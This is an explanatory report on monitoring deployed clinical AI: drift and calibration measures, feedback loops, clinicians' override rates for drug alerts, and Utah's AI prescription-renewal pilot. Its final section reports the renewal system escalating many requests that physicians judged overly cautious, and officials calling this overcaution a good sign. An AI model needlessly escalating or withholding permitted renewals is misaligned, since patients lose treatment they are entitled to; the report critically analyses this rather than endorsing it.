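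With very large samples, significance tests have the opposite problem and detect changes too small to matter in practice. Du Pisanie and colleagues consider 100,000 bank customers among whom the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test firmly rejects stability, although few bankers would care about the change.

Other measures may suit a lay committee better. Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest the overlap, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group. In the hospital example, it is 60% + 20% + 10%, or 90%. They argue that non-technical readers can understand the overlap without learning about p-values, but they did not test this with such readers. An overlap of 90% also sounds reassuring, so it could mislead a committee as a PSI of 0.05 does.

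A limit on how much any single group can change would be more useful here. The high-risk group grew by 50%, the largest relative change, while the low-risk group fell by ten points, the largest absolute change. du Pisanie and colleagues review a test of relative change and warn that very small groups trigger it too easily. Potgieter and colleagues prefer a limit on absolute change, because managers can understand a rule such as "no group may shift by more than five points". A relative limit or a plain count of high-risk patients would better suit a hospital worried about nurses' workload.

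### Harmless shifts and hidden failures

Even an exact measurement of a shift in scores doesn't show whether decisions have become worse. That depends on the kind of drift. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three kinds:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but patients with the same inputs still have the same outcomes. A clinic might take on younger patients.
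- Label shift: the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients who have it look the same as before, as with flu in winter.
- Concept drift: the same inputs now go with different outcomes, for instance after a change in treatment.

Concept drift can occur without changing the histogram. Suppose a newly approved drug raises potassium in patients who also take lisinopril, and the prescription system doesn't know which patients take the new drug. The requests and scores look the same as last month and the population stability index (PSI) is zero, but more approvals lead to harm.

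*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) demonstrated this with artificial drift in about 590,000 payment transactions. A combination of indicators that didn't require outcomes detected the drift every time the inputs had changed. It missed concept drift when the inputs stayed the same, as any method that uses only inputs and scores must.

A large shift can also be harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy over 1,280 cases falls by more than about 4.8 percentage points, a drop that chance would rarely produce. In one standard dataset for predicting people's incomes, the inputs shifted substantially but the model became more accurate. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), citing earlier studies, describes the link between input drift and loss of performance as weak.

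A drift alarm also doesn't show what caused the drift. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical online shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. An alarm goes off because visits by younger users have dropped. An advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers may have temporarily skewed the traffic, which requires no action. A competitor's sale may have changed how young people shop, which calls for retraining the model. Or a fault in the data pipeline may have corrupted the records, which calls for a repair. Engineers can tell these causes apart only by consulting other records, such as error logs and campaign dates. A hospital dashboard could help by marking software updates, new laboratory equipment and changes in guidelines on the same time axis as the scores.

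### Calibration, accuracy and the area under the curve

To find out whether the scores still mean what they used to, staff have to compare them with outcomes. A calibration plot does this by grouping cases with similar scores. Each group becomes a point, with its average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share of patients who had the event on the vertical axis. If predictions match outcomes, the points lie on the diagonal. Suppose a hospital finds this:

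| Predicted risk | Patients | Events expected | Events observed | Observed risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 70 | 10% |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | 80 | 40% |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 80 | 80% |

All three points lie above the diagonal because the model predicts half the real risk. If clinicians treat everyone whose predicted risk exceeds 30%, they miss the 200 patients in the middle row, whose real risk is 40%. Points based on few patients are imprecise, so the plot should show how many patients each point represents.

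The model in the table still ranks the groups correctly, and the most common headline figure, the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, measures only ranking. The curve plots the share of events caught against the share of event-free patients wrongly flagged, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An area of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Halving every score does not change the area, but it might stop most of the alerts at a fixed threshold.

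*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models for predicting acute kidney injury. Over nine years, the models kept ranking patients about as well as before, but their predicted risks drifted away from the observed ones.

The area under the curve also reveals little about errors at the threshold a hospital uses. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, and at that threshold a model flags 16 of them and 98 others. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are right, so the model's precision, or positive predictive value, is 14%. Its area under the curve could well be about 0.93, which a lay reader might take to mean that 93% of alerts are right. If deterioration became half as common, the area could stay at 0.93 while only about 8 of 107 alerts were right.

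Overall accuracy is no better. The model classifies 898 of the 1,000 patients correctly, or 90%, but a model that never raised an alert would score 98% and miss all 20 patients. A committee would learn more from being told that the model caught 16 patients, missed 4 and raised 98 false alarms. *From model failure to system harm* mentions a model in use across the US Veterans Health Administration whose precision fell over time as false alarms increased. It warns that monitoring limited to ranking measures can miss such changes in staff workload.

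### When a useful system appears to fail

Precision has a weakness of its own. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would have the event without treatment. Clinicians treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the events:

| | Without treatment | With treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Events among the 900 not flagged | 10 | 10 |
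| Precision | 40% | 20% |
| Share of all events that the model flagged | 80% | 67% |
| Share of unflagged patients without an event | 98.9% | 98.9% |

The model is as good as before and has helped spare 20 patients, but its measured precision has halved. On a calibration plot, it now appears to overestimate the risk of the patients it flags.

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh made this argument early on, in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (2019). They wrote that the more effective the model and the treatment are, the faster the model appears to degrade.

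Retraining the model on recent data, the obvious response, can harm patients. In the table, a retrained model would assign a 20% risk to patients like the 100. If clinicians treat only patients above 30%, they would stop treating this group, and the 20 events that treatment had been preventing would occur.

ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports that Vaid and colleagues simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive-care admissions. A model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity, the share of event-free patients it correctly left unflagged, after one retraining. A new mortality model built after a kidney-injury model had come into use lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. When both models started at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. Losses in a real hospital would depend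 on how often clinicians act on the predictions and how well the treatment works. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to track the patients whom predictions have affected.

Good figures can also mislead. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe a model that estimates survival to help decide who gets a machine that takes over the work of the lungs. It gives a patient with lung failure and a previous stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival, which is below the hospital's 10% cut-off. The patient does not get the machine and dies, which seems to confirm the prediction, and after retraining the model predicts 0% for similar patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model can harm patients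 in this way and still rank them well by risk afterwards. It also shows that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because it has changed nothing.

### Separating the model from the treatment

The cleanest remedy is to hide the predictions for a random sample of patients and measure the model's accuracy on them. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) object in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* that this may endanger patients once clinicians rely on the predictions. A trial that randomly assigns whole wards or hospitals to use the model measures its benefit directly, but Balcarcel and colleagues note that such trials can take years, and the model may be out of date by then.

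Ansari and colleagues propose a calculation instead. In simple cases it amounts to adding the prevented events back:

corrected precision = measured precision + (events prevented / patients flagged)

In the example, adding the prevented events (20 out of 100) to the 20% gives the original 40%. The number of prevented events has to be estimated from how much the treatment lowers risk and how many more patients received it because of the model. In simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones, while the uncorrected precision had a relative error of about 65% when the share of patients treated had risen by 16 percentage points.

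The correction is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital believed that treatment had prevented 30 events, the corrected precision would be 50%, and a model that had got worse could appear sound. The estimate requires data on everything that influences both who gets treated and how they fare, and nobody can verify that such data are complete. The method also assumes that each patient gets one yes-or-no prediction and that the model influences care only through its alerts. If that last assumption holds, the share of unflagged patients without an event needs no correction, as the last row of the table shows. This share is therefore useful on a dashboard, though it does not measure false alarms.

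Another approach is to have the model estimate a patient's risk both with and without treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues favour this but caution that it needs very rich data, ideally from randomised trials. For any of these remedies, the log has to record whether the clinician saw the prediction and what treatment followed. Balcarcel and colleagues add that when clinicians follow a model's advice closely, an apparent fall in its accuracy could be a sign of success.

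### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Precision, calibration and the area under the curve cannot be calculated until outcomes are known. A bank that defines default over 12 months has to wait 12 months to check a prediction. Solozobov calls the wait between a decision and its outcome the blind period. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), an alarm set to go off when precision fell by more than 5% lagged behind the drift by several steps when outcomes arrived a week late. When they arrived a month late, the alarm never went off, but the simulation lasted only about 33 days, so there was little time for it to do so.

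Outcomes that are reported late also distort charts. Suppose the system causes 20 harms every month, and clinics report 8 of them within the first month and the rest over the following three. The latest point on the chart will always show 8, so harm will always seem to have just fallen. A dashboard can avoid this by counting only harms reported within the first month for every point, or by marking recent months as incomplete.

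Some software estimates accuracy without waiting for outcomes. If the 820 approvals in March have an average score of 0.956 and the scores are well calibrated, about 784 of them should be appropriate. But if the new drug that raises potassium comes into use, the estimate stays at 784 however many patients are harmed. Solozobov points out that such estimates tend to be too optimistic during concept drift, when an accurate figure matters most.

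Substitute outcomes can shorten the wait. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with imaging software's predictions. Staff then inspect the disagreements. The language model can misread a report, and if the radiologist saw the software's prediction before writing the report, the report is not an independent reference standard.

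*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) belongs to a line of work that combines many automated judgements with a few by experts. In the simplest version, an automated checker might mark 8% of 10,000 decisions as wrong. In a random sample of 200 of those decisions, the checker marks 9% as wrong and experts mark 6%. The checker overstates the error rate by three points in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 5%. The experts' sample has to be random, and one this small leaves a good deal of uncertainty.

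### Monitoring by formal tests

Dolin and colleagues argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests that have known error rates. They cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after release. They separate two questions that dashboards often run together: whether the data have changed, and whether the system now performs worse by more than a tolerance τ that the hospital sets in advance. For the question about performance, the test starts from the assumption

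accuracy before − accuracy now ≤ τ

and raises an alarm only if the data make that assumption implausible. Say the system got 95% of 400 decisions right before release and gets 90% of another 400 right now, with a tolerance of two points. The measured drop is five points, but if the true drop were exactly two, chance would produce a result at least this bad about 5.3% of the time. At the usual 5% standard, there is no alarm. With 800 decisions in each sample and the same percentages, the figure is about 1% and the alarm goes off. A silent alarm may therefore mean only that the sample was too small.

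Dolin and colleagues propose testing a model's performance when a change in the data is detected, then looking for the affected patients if performance has dropped. They acknowledge that outcomes are scarce and that tests on many inputs at once need large samples. Their tests also treat the cases within each period as independent, which is doubtful when one physician or one batch of faulty test strips affects many patients. They considered letting the model update itself continually, but that also needs frequent outcomes, and auditors would have to review a system that keeps changing.

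A larger gap is that Dolin and colleagues leave causes to future work. A test of precision on the 100 flagged patients would correctly detect the fall from 40% to 20%, but could lead a committee to switch off a useful system. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that ignoring treatment can increase false alarms. It offers a control chart that accounts for treatment under certain assumptions, though the alarm can be delayed if clinicians trust the model too much.

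Repeated testing also makes false alarms more likely. Twelve independent monthly tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) addresses this with a test that runs continuously, limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole period, and raises an alarm only when harm exceeds a set tolerance. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) raises a different objection, that monitoring might aim to keep patients' exposure to a faulty model as short as possible instead of only estimating how its performance has changed. A hospital with that aim might accept more false alarms to get earlier warnings.

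Choosing the tolerance takes clinical judgement more than statistics, so clinicians and patient advocates can do it. Suppose a committee will accept wrong approvals in up to 4% of cases and wants an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate reaches 6%. A statistician can calculate that this requires checking about 680 approvals against a reference standard. At 200 a month, that would take about three and a half months.

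## Hospital records: how often clinicians override and whether they are right

The longest record of override rates comes from hospitals' drug-safety alerts. When a physician orders a drug, the prescribing software checks the order against the patient's record and may warn, for example, that the patient is allergic to the drug or that the dose is too high for failing kidneys. The physician overrides the alert by placing the order anyway. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules and involve no AI, and most of the data are about ten years old or older. The data are useful here because some researchers not only counted overrides but also had experts review patients' charts and judge whether the overrides were right.

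Here the physician makes the decision and the software issues an alert about it, unlike in the prescription example. A justified override therefore means the alert was wrong or useless for that patient.

### What experts found in the charts

Nanji, Seger and colleagues (2017), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, studied three years of alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital. Prescribers overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of overrides were appropriate by experts' criteria. These two percentages can't be combined to calculate the share of alerts wrongly dismissed, because they seem to cover different sets of alerts. The experts judged at least 62% of overrides appropriate for each of those three alert types, so the average of about 60% probably includes other types, such as warnings about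 age and kidney function. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), a review of 23 studies, lists an override rate of 46.2% for the same hospital data, and this rate may also include those other types.

The same group's outpatient study covered about two million medication orders, which triggered 157,483 alerts. Prescribers overrode 52.6% of them. The researchers checked 600 overrides against patients' charts and judged 53% appropriate. If that sample was typical, prescribers wrongly overrode about 25 of every 100 alerts. The researchers did not judge the alerts that prescribers accepted.

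A later study followed six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston from July 2016 to April 2017, after the hospital had replaced its own prescribing software with a commercial product. Prescribers overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts. Two pharmacists examined 2,448 overrides of selected kinds and found 81.6% appropriate.

These averages combine very different alerts. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the share of alerts that prescribers overrode, and the second is the share of judged overrides that experts considered appropriate:

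| Alert type | Inpatients, 2009–2012 | Outpatients, 2009–2011 | Intensive care, 2016–2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 82% / 97% | 77% / 92% | 84% / 83% |
| Drug interaction | 68% / 62% | 60% / 12% | 92% / 82% |
| Duplicate drug | 52% / 98% | 29% / 82% | not studied |
| Kidney function | no figure / 2% | 78% / 12% | 97% / 88% |
| Age | no figure / 26% | 79% / 39% | 2% / 14% |

Outpatient prescribers overrode 77% of allergy alerts and 78% of kidney alerts, but experts approved of 92% of the allergy overrides and 12% of the kidney ones. A dashboard of override rates would show almost no difference between the two. Allergy alerts often fire for a drug that the patient has since taken without trouble, so overriding them is usually sensible.

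The kidney row also shows how an override rate can rise because the software got worse. An earlier study of intensive care at the Boston hospital, using data from 2009 to 2011, found that prescribers overrode 74% of kidney alerts and that 27% of those overrides were appropriate. Under the commercial software, they overrode 97%, and 88% of those overrides were appropriate. The new product warned about routine potassium and magnesium orders, which the old one did not, and these warnings accounted for about half of the kidney overrides. A committee that saw only the override rates might have concluded that prescribers had become careless. EHRIntelligence's *Users Override Clinical Decision Support Alerts at High Rates* describes a recently installed system in which prescribers overrode every kidney alert, which made the rate uninformative.

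A few clinicians who trigger many alerts can strongly affect the overall override rate. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, 40 of 584 prescribers triggered almost half of the 4,120 kidney alerts and overrode 90.5% of theirs. The other 544 had an average override rate of 70%. The overall rate of 78.2% describes neither group well, and a hospital might achieve more by talking to those 40 prescribers than by retraining all 584.

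Logs can also miss overrides. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* found that many physicians who appeared to accept an alert later ordered the same drug again, so it counted an identical prescription within 48 hours as an override. Direct observation avoids some of these problems but yields small samples. *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018) observed prescribers on three English cardiology wards overriding 69% of 199 alerts, so high override rates are not limited to American software.

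### Whether wrong overrides lead to harm

The intensive-care researchers in Boston also looked for injuries caused by the drugs, and found 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The difference remained after they adjusted for age, sex and severity of illness. The reviewers who judged the injuries did not know how their colleagues had classified the overrides, which makes the result more credible. Poly and colleagues report that only 5 of their 23 studies looked at adverse drug events, and all 5 found more of them after inappropriate overrides.

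The evidence of harm is weaker than the sixfold difference suggests. The Boston study found 56 events, and reviewers considered only four definitely due to the drug. Thirty-six of the events were prolonged QT intervals, a change on the heart tracing that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but is not an injury.

Part of the association may come from how overrides and adverse events were defined. The criteria for an appropriate override took account of the patient's QT interval before the order, and an interval above 500 milliseconds afterwards counted as an adverse event. An override for a patient who started with a long interval was therefore more likely both to be judged inappropriate and to be followed by an adverse event. One patient whose interval was 535 milliseconds on admission had a cardiac arrest after an override and later died, but the reviewers judged the override only possibly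 related.

### Alert fatigue and seconds on screen

Alert fatigue occurs when people who receive many irrelevant warnings start to dismiss warnings without considering them. It leads prescribers to reject the machine's advice, while automation bias leads them to accept it, but in both cases they act out of habit instead of checking. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) distinguish two possible mechanisms. In cognitive overload, clinicians have too much work and too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. In desensitization, they stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. A hospital should respond to overload by reducing the total number of alerts, and to desensitization by looking for the few that keep repeating.

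Timing also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason. A few reported less fatigue from poor alerts, but only because they had stopped relying on alerts altogether. According to *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, nobody knows how many irrelevant alerts clinicians can tolerate, and override rates were still as high as a decade earlier.

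The best-known timing data come from Duke University's hospitals and clinics, where Elias, Peterson and colleagues measured how long 1.2 million pop-up alerts stayed on clinicians' screens over 17 months (*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, 2019). Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under 3 seconds. The median clinician spent less than a minute a month on them, so Elias and colleagues suspect that the interruptions cause more fatigue than the lost time does.

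Clinicians accepted inpatient alerts about as quickly as they refused them, taking a median of 2.2 seconds to accept and 2.5 seconds to cancel or exit. This matters when interpreting an agreement rate, because an "accept" in the log is no better evidence that the clinician read the alert than a "cancel" is.

Most of the Duke alerts were about missing data, billing or forgotten tasks, and about 4% concerned patient safety. The safety alerts stayed open longer, for a median of 5.2 seconds. The study left out drug-interaction and duplicate-drug alerts because the software could not time them accurately, so it does not show how long prescribers looked at many of the warnings whose overrides experts have judged.

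A clinician who closes an unfamiliar 40-word warning after two seconds has not read it through, because that takes about ten seconds at an ordinary reading speed. But a clinician who has seen the same warning fifty times may recognize it and know the answer at once, and Elias and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. When Duke introduced an alert about high blood pressure, which asked clinicians to choose or type a response, the median time they spent on it fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 in the third. Clinicians may have stopped thinking about the alert or learned where to click.

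Long response times prove even less. Clinicians took a median of 7.1 seconds to answer inpatient alerts that required a typed answer or a menu choice, and they spent some of that time typing. Elias and colleagues could not determine whether more time led to better care.

A clinician's actions after an alert are a stronger clue. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* followed 616 alerts that primary care clinicians could open when they chose. Clinicians went straight to the patient's record after only 34% of openings. The figure was 55% for alerts that recommended a medication and 28% for those that only gave information, which may have needed no further check. When clinicians did not go straight to the record, the alert still stayed on screen for a median of 15 seconds, far longer than the alerts at Duke.

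### Override rates for current AI tools

Newer AI tools have added to this load. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (2026) describes inpatient and intensive-care staff who get dozens of alerts per shift and must verify risk scores and explain any departure from the AI's recommendation. If rejecting advice requires a written justification and accepting it takes one click, busy clinicians have a reason to accept, and the override rate may fall even though the advice is no better.

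Published override rates for these tools are scarce. Waldock, Guni and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, reviewed 50 studies found in searches up to December 2024. They write that four studies documented override rates, ranging from 12% to 38%, but later write that only one did. The range deserves little weight until someone resolves this contradiction.

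Even if it is correct, an override rate of 12% to 38% does not show that clinicians trust AI more than they trusted the older alerts, because rejecting a diagnosis differs from clicking past an allergy warning. The rate also does not show whether the clinicians were right. Three quarters of the 50 studies tested software on stored patient data, so clinicians had no chance to override it.

A newer study, *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), had experts judge both the AI's and the physicians' recommendations. It examined a virtual urgent care clinic run by Cedars-Sinai, a health system in Los Angeles, where software questions patients in a chat and offers recommendations to the physician when its confidence is high enough. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the AI and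 the physician agreed in 262 of 461 visits (56.8%), and experts rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' in 67.1%. The experts scored the AI higher in 20.8% of visits, the physician higher in 11.3%, and the two equal in the rest.

The remaining 43.2% can't be called an override rate because nobody knows whether the physicians scrolled down far enough to see the AI's suggestions, as Caroline Goldzweig, one of the senior authors, explains in ConsultantLive's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds AI Tool Could Improve Care*. Not every disagreement contains an error, either. The experts gave the two sides different scores in about 148 visits, so at least 51 of the 199 disagreements must have received equal scores.

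The experts' preference for the AI is also open to doubt. ACSH's *Is the Chatbot Smarter Than Your Doctor?* notes that they knew which recommendations came from the software, and that a third expert had to break a tie in nearly 60% of disagreements. Two of the study's authors disclosed ties to K Health, the company behind the software, according to HCPLive (2025). The study also covers only cases in which the AI was confident, and physicians may do comparatively better in the others.

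Some organizations now measure errors instead of agreement. The *Phase 1 Landscape Report* from the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society mentions urgent care settings where AI-assisted work reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. These figures are much closer to what a hospital committee wants to know, provided whoever counts the errors does so independently of the AI.

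Counts of use matter too, because people who never open a tool leave no overrides in its log. A falling number of overrides could therefore mean that clinicians have stopped using the tool. In *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, emergency department staff used a new tool less and less over four weeks.

### The fall from 87.64% to 33.29%

One recent paper appears to show that better confidence scores can more than halve the override rate. In fact, no clinician overrode anything in it. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, had a language model produce diagnoses for 6,689 old cardiovascular cases from a Boston hospital. A formula then decided whether each diagnosis counted as accepted or overridden:

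score = (weight 1 × confidence) + (weight 2 × similarity) + (weight 3 × length)

The formula computes a weighted score from confidence, similarity and length. The language model rated its own confidence. Similarity measures how closely its diagnosis matches the one physicians recorded. Diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters get full marks for length. If the score falls below a threshold, the formula records an override. The weights and the threshold depend on "transparency", the model's rating of how clearly it explained itself.

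Take a diagnosis with a confidence score of 0.9 and a suitable length, but a similarity of only 0.2, a poor match with the physicians' diagnosis:

| Model's rating of its own transparency | Score | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.45 + 0.06 + 0.20 = 0.71 | 0.55 | Accepted |
| Moderate | 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.65 | Accepted |
| Low | 0.36 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.56 | 0.70 | Overridden |

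A confident diagnosis can thus count as accepted under the formula even if it barely resembles the physicians' own. The paper's main result, an override rate of 99.3% at low confidence and 1.7% at high confidence, largely reflects the inclusion of confidence in the formula rather than how clinicians behave.

The fall from 87.64% to 33.29% came from adjusting the formula's settings between versions. Setting every threshold to zero would have reduced the rate to 0% without changing any diagnosis. Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues attribute the fall partly to better accuracy, but they don't compare how many diagnoses were correct before and after, so there is no evidence that decisions improved. The formula would also be unusable for a new patient, because it needs the physicians' diagnosis to calculate similarity. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet compared their results with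 real physicians' overrides, so the simulated rates do not yet support a supplier's claim that clinicians trust the system.

### How far to trust the experts

The drug-alert studies avoid that problem because real prescribers made the decisions and people with clinical training judged them. The judges usually agreed. Poly and colleagues report kappa values from 0.79 to 0.97, where kappa measures agreement beyond chance and 1 is perfect. But the judges in each study applied shared written criteria, which the researchers had revised until everyone accepted them. High agreement shows that the judges applied the criteria consistently, but different criteria could have produced a different answer.

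Two studies of the same six intensive care units in Boston, with overlapping dates, reached very different results. In the larger one, experts considered 82% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate. In *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018), they considered none of 15 appropriate. The second study included only overrides for which the prescriber had chosen "Inaccurate warning" as the reason, and it counted an override as inappropriate if the combination put the patient at any risk of the harm in question, however rare. An intensive-care physician who prescribes such a combination and watches the heart monitor may well be acting sensibly, but the override would still count as inappropriate under that rule.

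Published figures for how often clinicians are right to override outpatient drug interaction alerts also differ. Poly and colleagues list 12%. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, which appears to draw on the same alerts from the same years, experts approved of 68.2% of 496 interaction overrides. The sample was not representative, since it took eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, but these prescribers are unlikely to be right more often than others. Different criteria might explain the gap, or the 12% may be a copying error, since the outpatient study gives the same figure for kidney alerts.

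Experts also work from charts, which often omit what the prescriber knew or intended. The experts can see what the prescriber did, which may influence their judgment. Most of these studies judged only overrides, so they cannot show how often prescribers followed bad advice. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* also sampled accepted alerts, but only from 20 types of alert that physicians often overrode.

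Differences between types of alert are more reliable than the overall percentages. Experts approved of most allergy overrides in all three settings in the table, and Poly and colleagues report approval rates of 63% to 100% across their studies. A hospital can therefore reasonably remove allergy warnings for drugs a patient has already tolerated. For drug interactions, the range is 0% to 95%, and a hospital would have to agree on what counts as an acceptable risk before judging whether its prescribers override too much.

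## Utah's published figures on AI prescription renewals

Utah's figures on AI prescription renewals show how often a company's own physicians agreed with its system. They are less informative than the drug-alert studies, in which experts reviewed patients' charts to judge whether clinicians had been right. State officials have presented Utah's figures as encouraging.

### The system and its launch

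Doctronic is a telehealth company founded by Adam Oskowitz, a physician, and Matt Pavelle, a technology entrepreneur. Utah normally lets only licensed professionals prescribe, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can suspend such rules while a company tests a product under supervision. The Office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed a contract in October 2025 (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*). The Utah Department of Commerce announced the launch in January 2026 (*Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*).

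A patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system reads the label and checks Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. A chatbot then asks why the patient takes the drug and whether it works. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. The system either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or escalates the request to a physician. It may not start a patient on a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists about 190 permitted drugs, including lisinopril, the drug in the invented log entry.

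If the system can't identify the patient or read the label, it gives the patient an email address for technical support. A dashboard that counts only approvals and escalations would leave these patients out.

### What the company has to report

The agreement requires Doctronic to tell the Office every month how many requests its system accepted and denied, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. It sensibly requires separate rates for acceptances and denials. "Denied" seems to include requests listed as escalated in the published figures, so a patient whose request was counted as denied may still have received the drug from a physician.

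The company must also send redacted excerpts from a random sample of successful and unsuccessful cases, along with complaints and any adverse health outcomes it learns of. It has promised to log every decision point and make the log available for review. The Office posts summaries for the public.

The agreement names benchmarks, such as how often the system agrees with physicians, but sets no numbers for them. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. The company's system must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce.

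### Which review rules apply now

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and physicians review all of them afterwards. After that, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Press accounts differ on what checks follow the initial review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in phase two. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that the company would sample 10% of interactions after the initial review. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described physicians checking the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the system works alone.

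The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* is the newest official account and covers events up to October 2026. Under the one change to the agreement that it confirms, each medication group now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the Office approves. It mentions no cut in phase-two reviews. In April, the state told the medical board that clinicians must review phase-two prescriptions soon after the system issues them, and it reserved random sampling for phase three. Phase two therefore still appears to require review of every prescription, and the 10% figure probably belongs to phase three. The Office can amend the protocol in writing, though, so this could change later.

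The new rule for moving to phase two improves on the old one, which would have let blood thinners advance with the other drugs even if only a few of the first 250 patients took them. But the new rule counts prescriptions instead of patients. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many people return almost immediately for a second or third prescription, so 250 prescriptions could come from far fewer than 250 people.

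### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published a data sheet on the first five months. TechTarget and Fierce Healthcare report that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information about the rest. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

Overall agreement is then:

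0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 = 0.85

Out of 1,000 requests, physicians would have agreed with the system's decision on about 848. They would have questioned 65 renewals that the system recommended and found 87 escalations unnecessary. If "overly cautious" means that the physician would have renewed the prescription, physicians favoured renewal in 742 cases, so a program that approved every request would have matched their judgment 74% of the time. The system's 85% is higher, but by less than the headline figure of 91% suggests.

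Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give the number of cases, so the precision of these percentages is unclear. If there were 250 requests, the system would have recommended about 180 renewals and escalated about 70 requests. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% agreement on renewals would be 86% to 95%. The interval for the 69% agreement on escalations would be wider, at 56% to 79%, because there were fewer of them. For overall agreement, the interval would be 80% to 89%.

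State officials describe the system as cautious. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, calls its general overcaution a good sign. Zach Boyd, who heads the Office, made a similar point in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). But by the first physicians' judgments, 43% of the disagreements (65 of 152) were about renewals that the system would have approved. Caution can also delay a patient's treatment.

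Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more after seeing which escalations physicians thought unnecessary. If it does, the renewals will include more borderline cases, and the 91% from the first five months may no longer apply.

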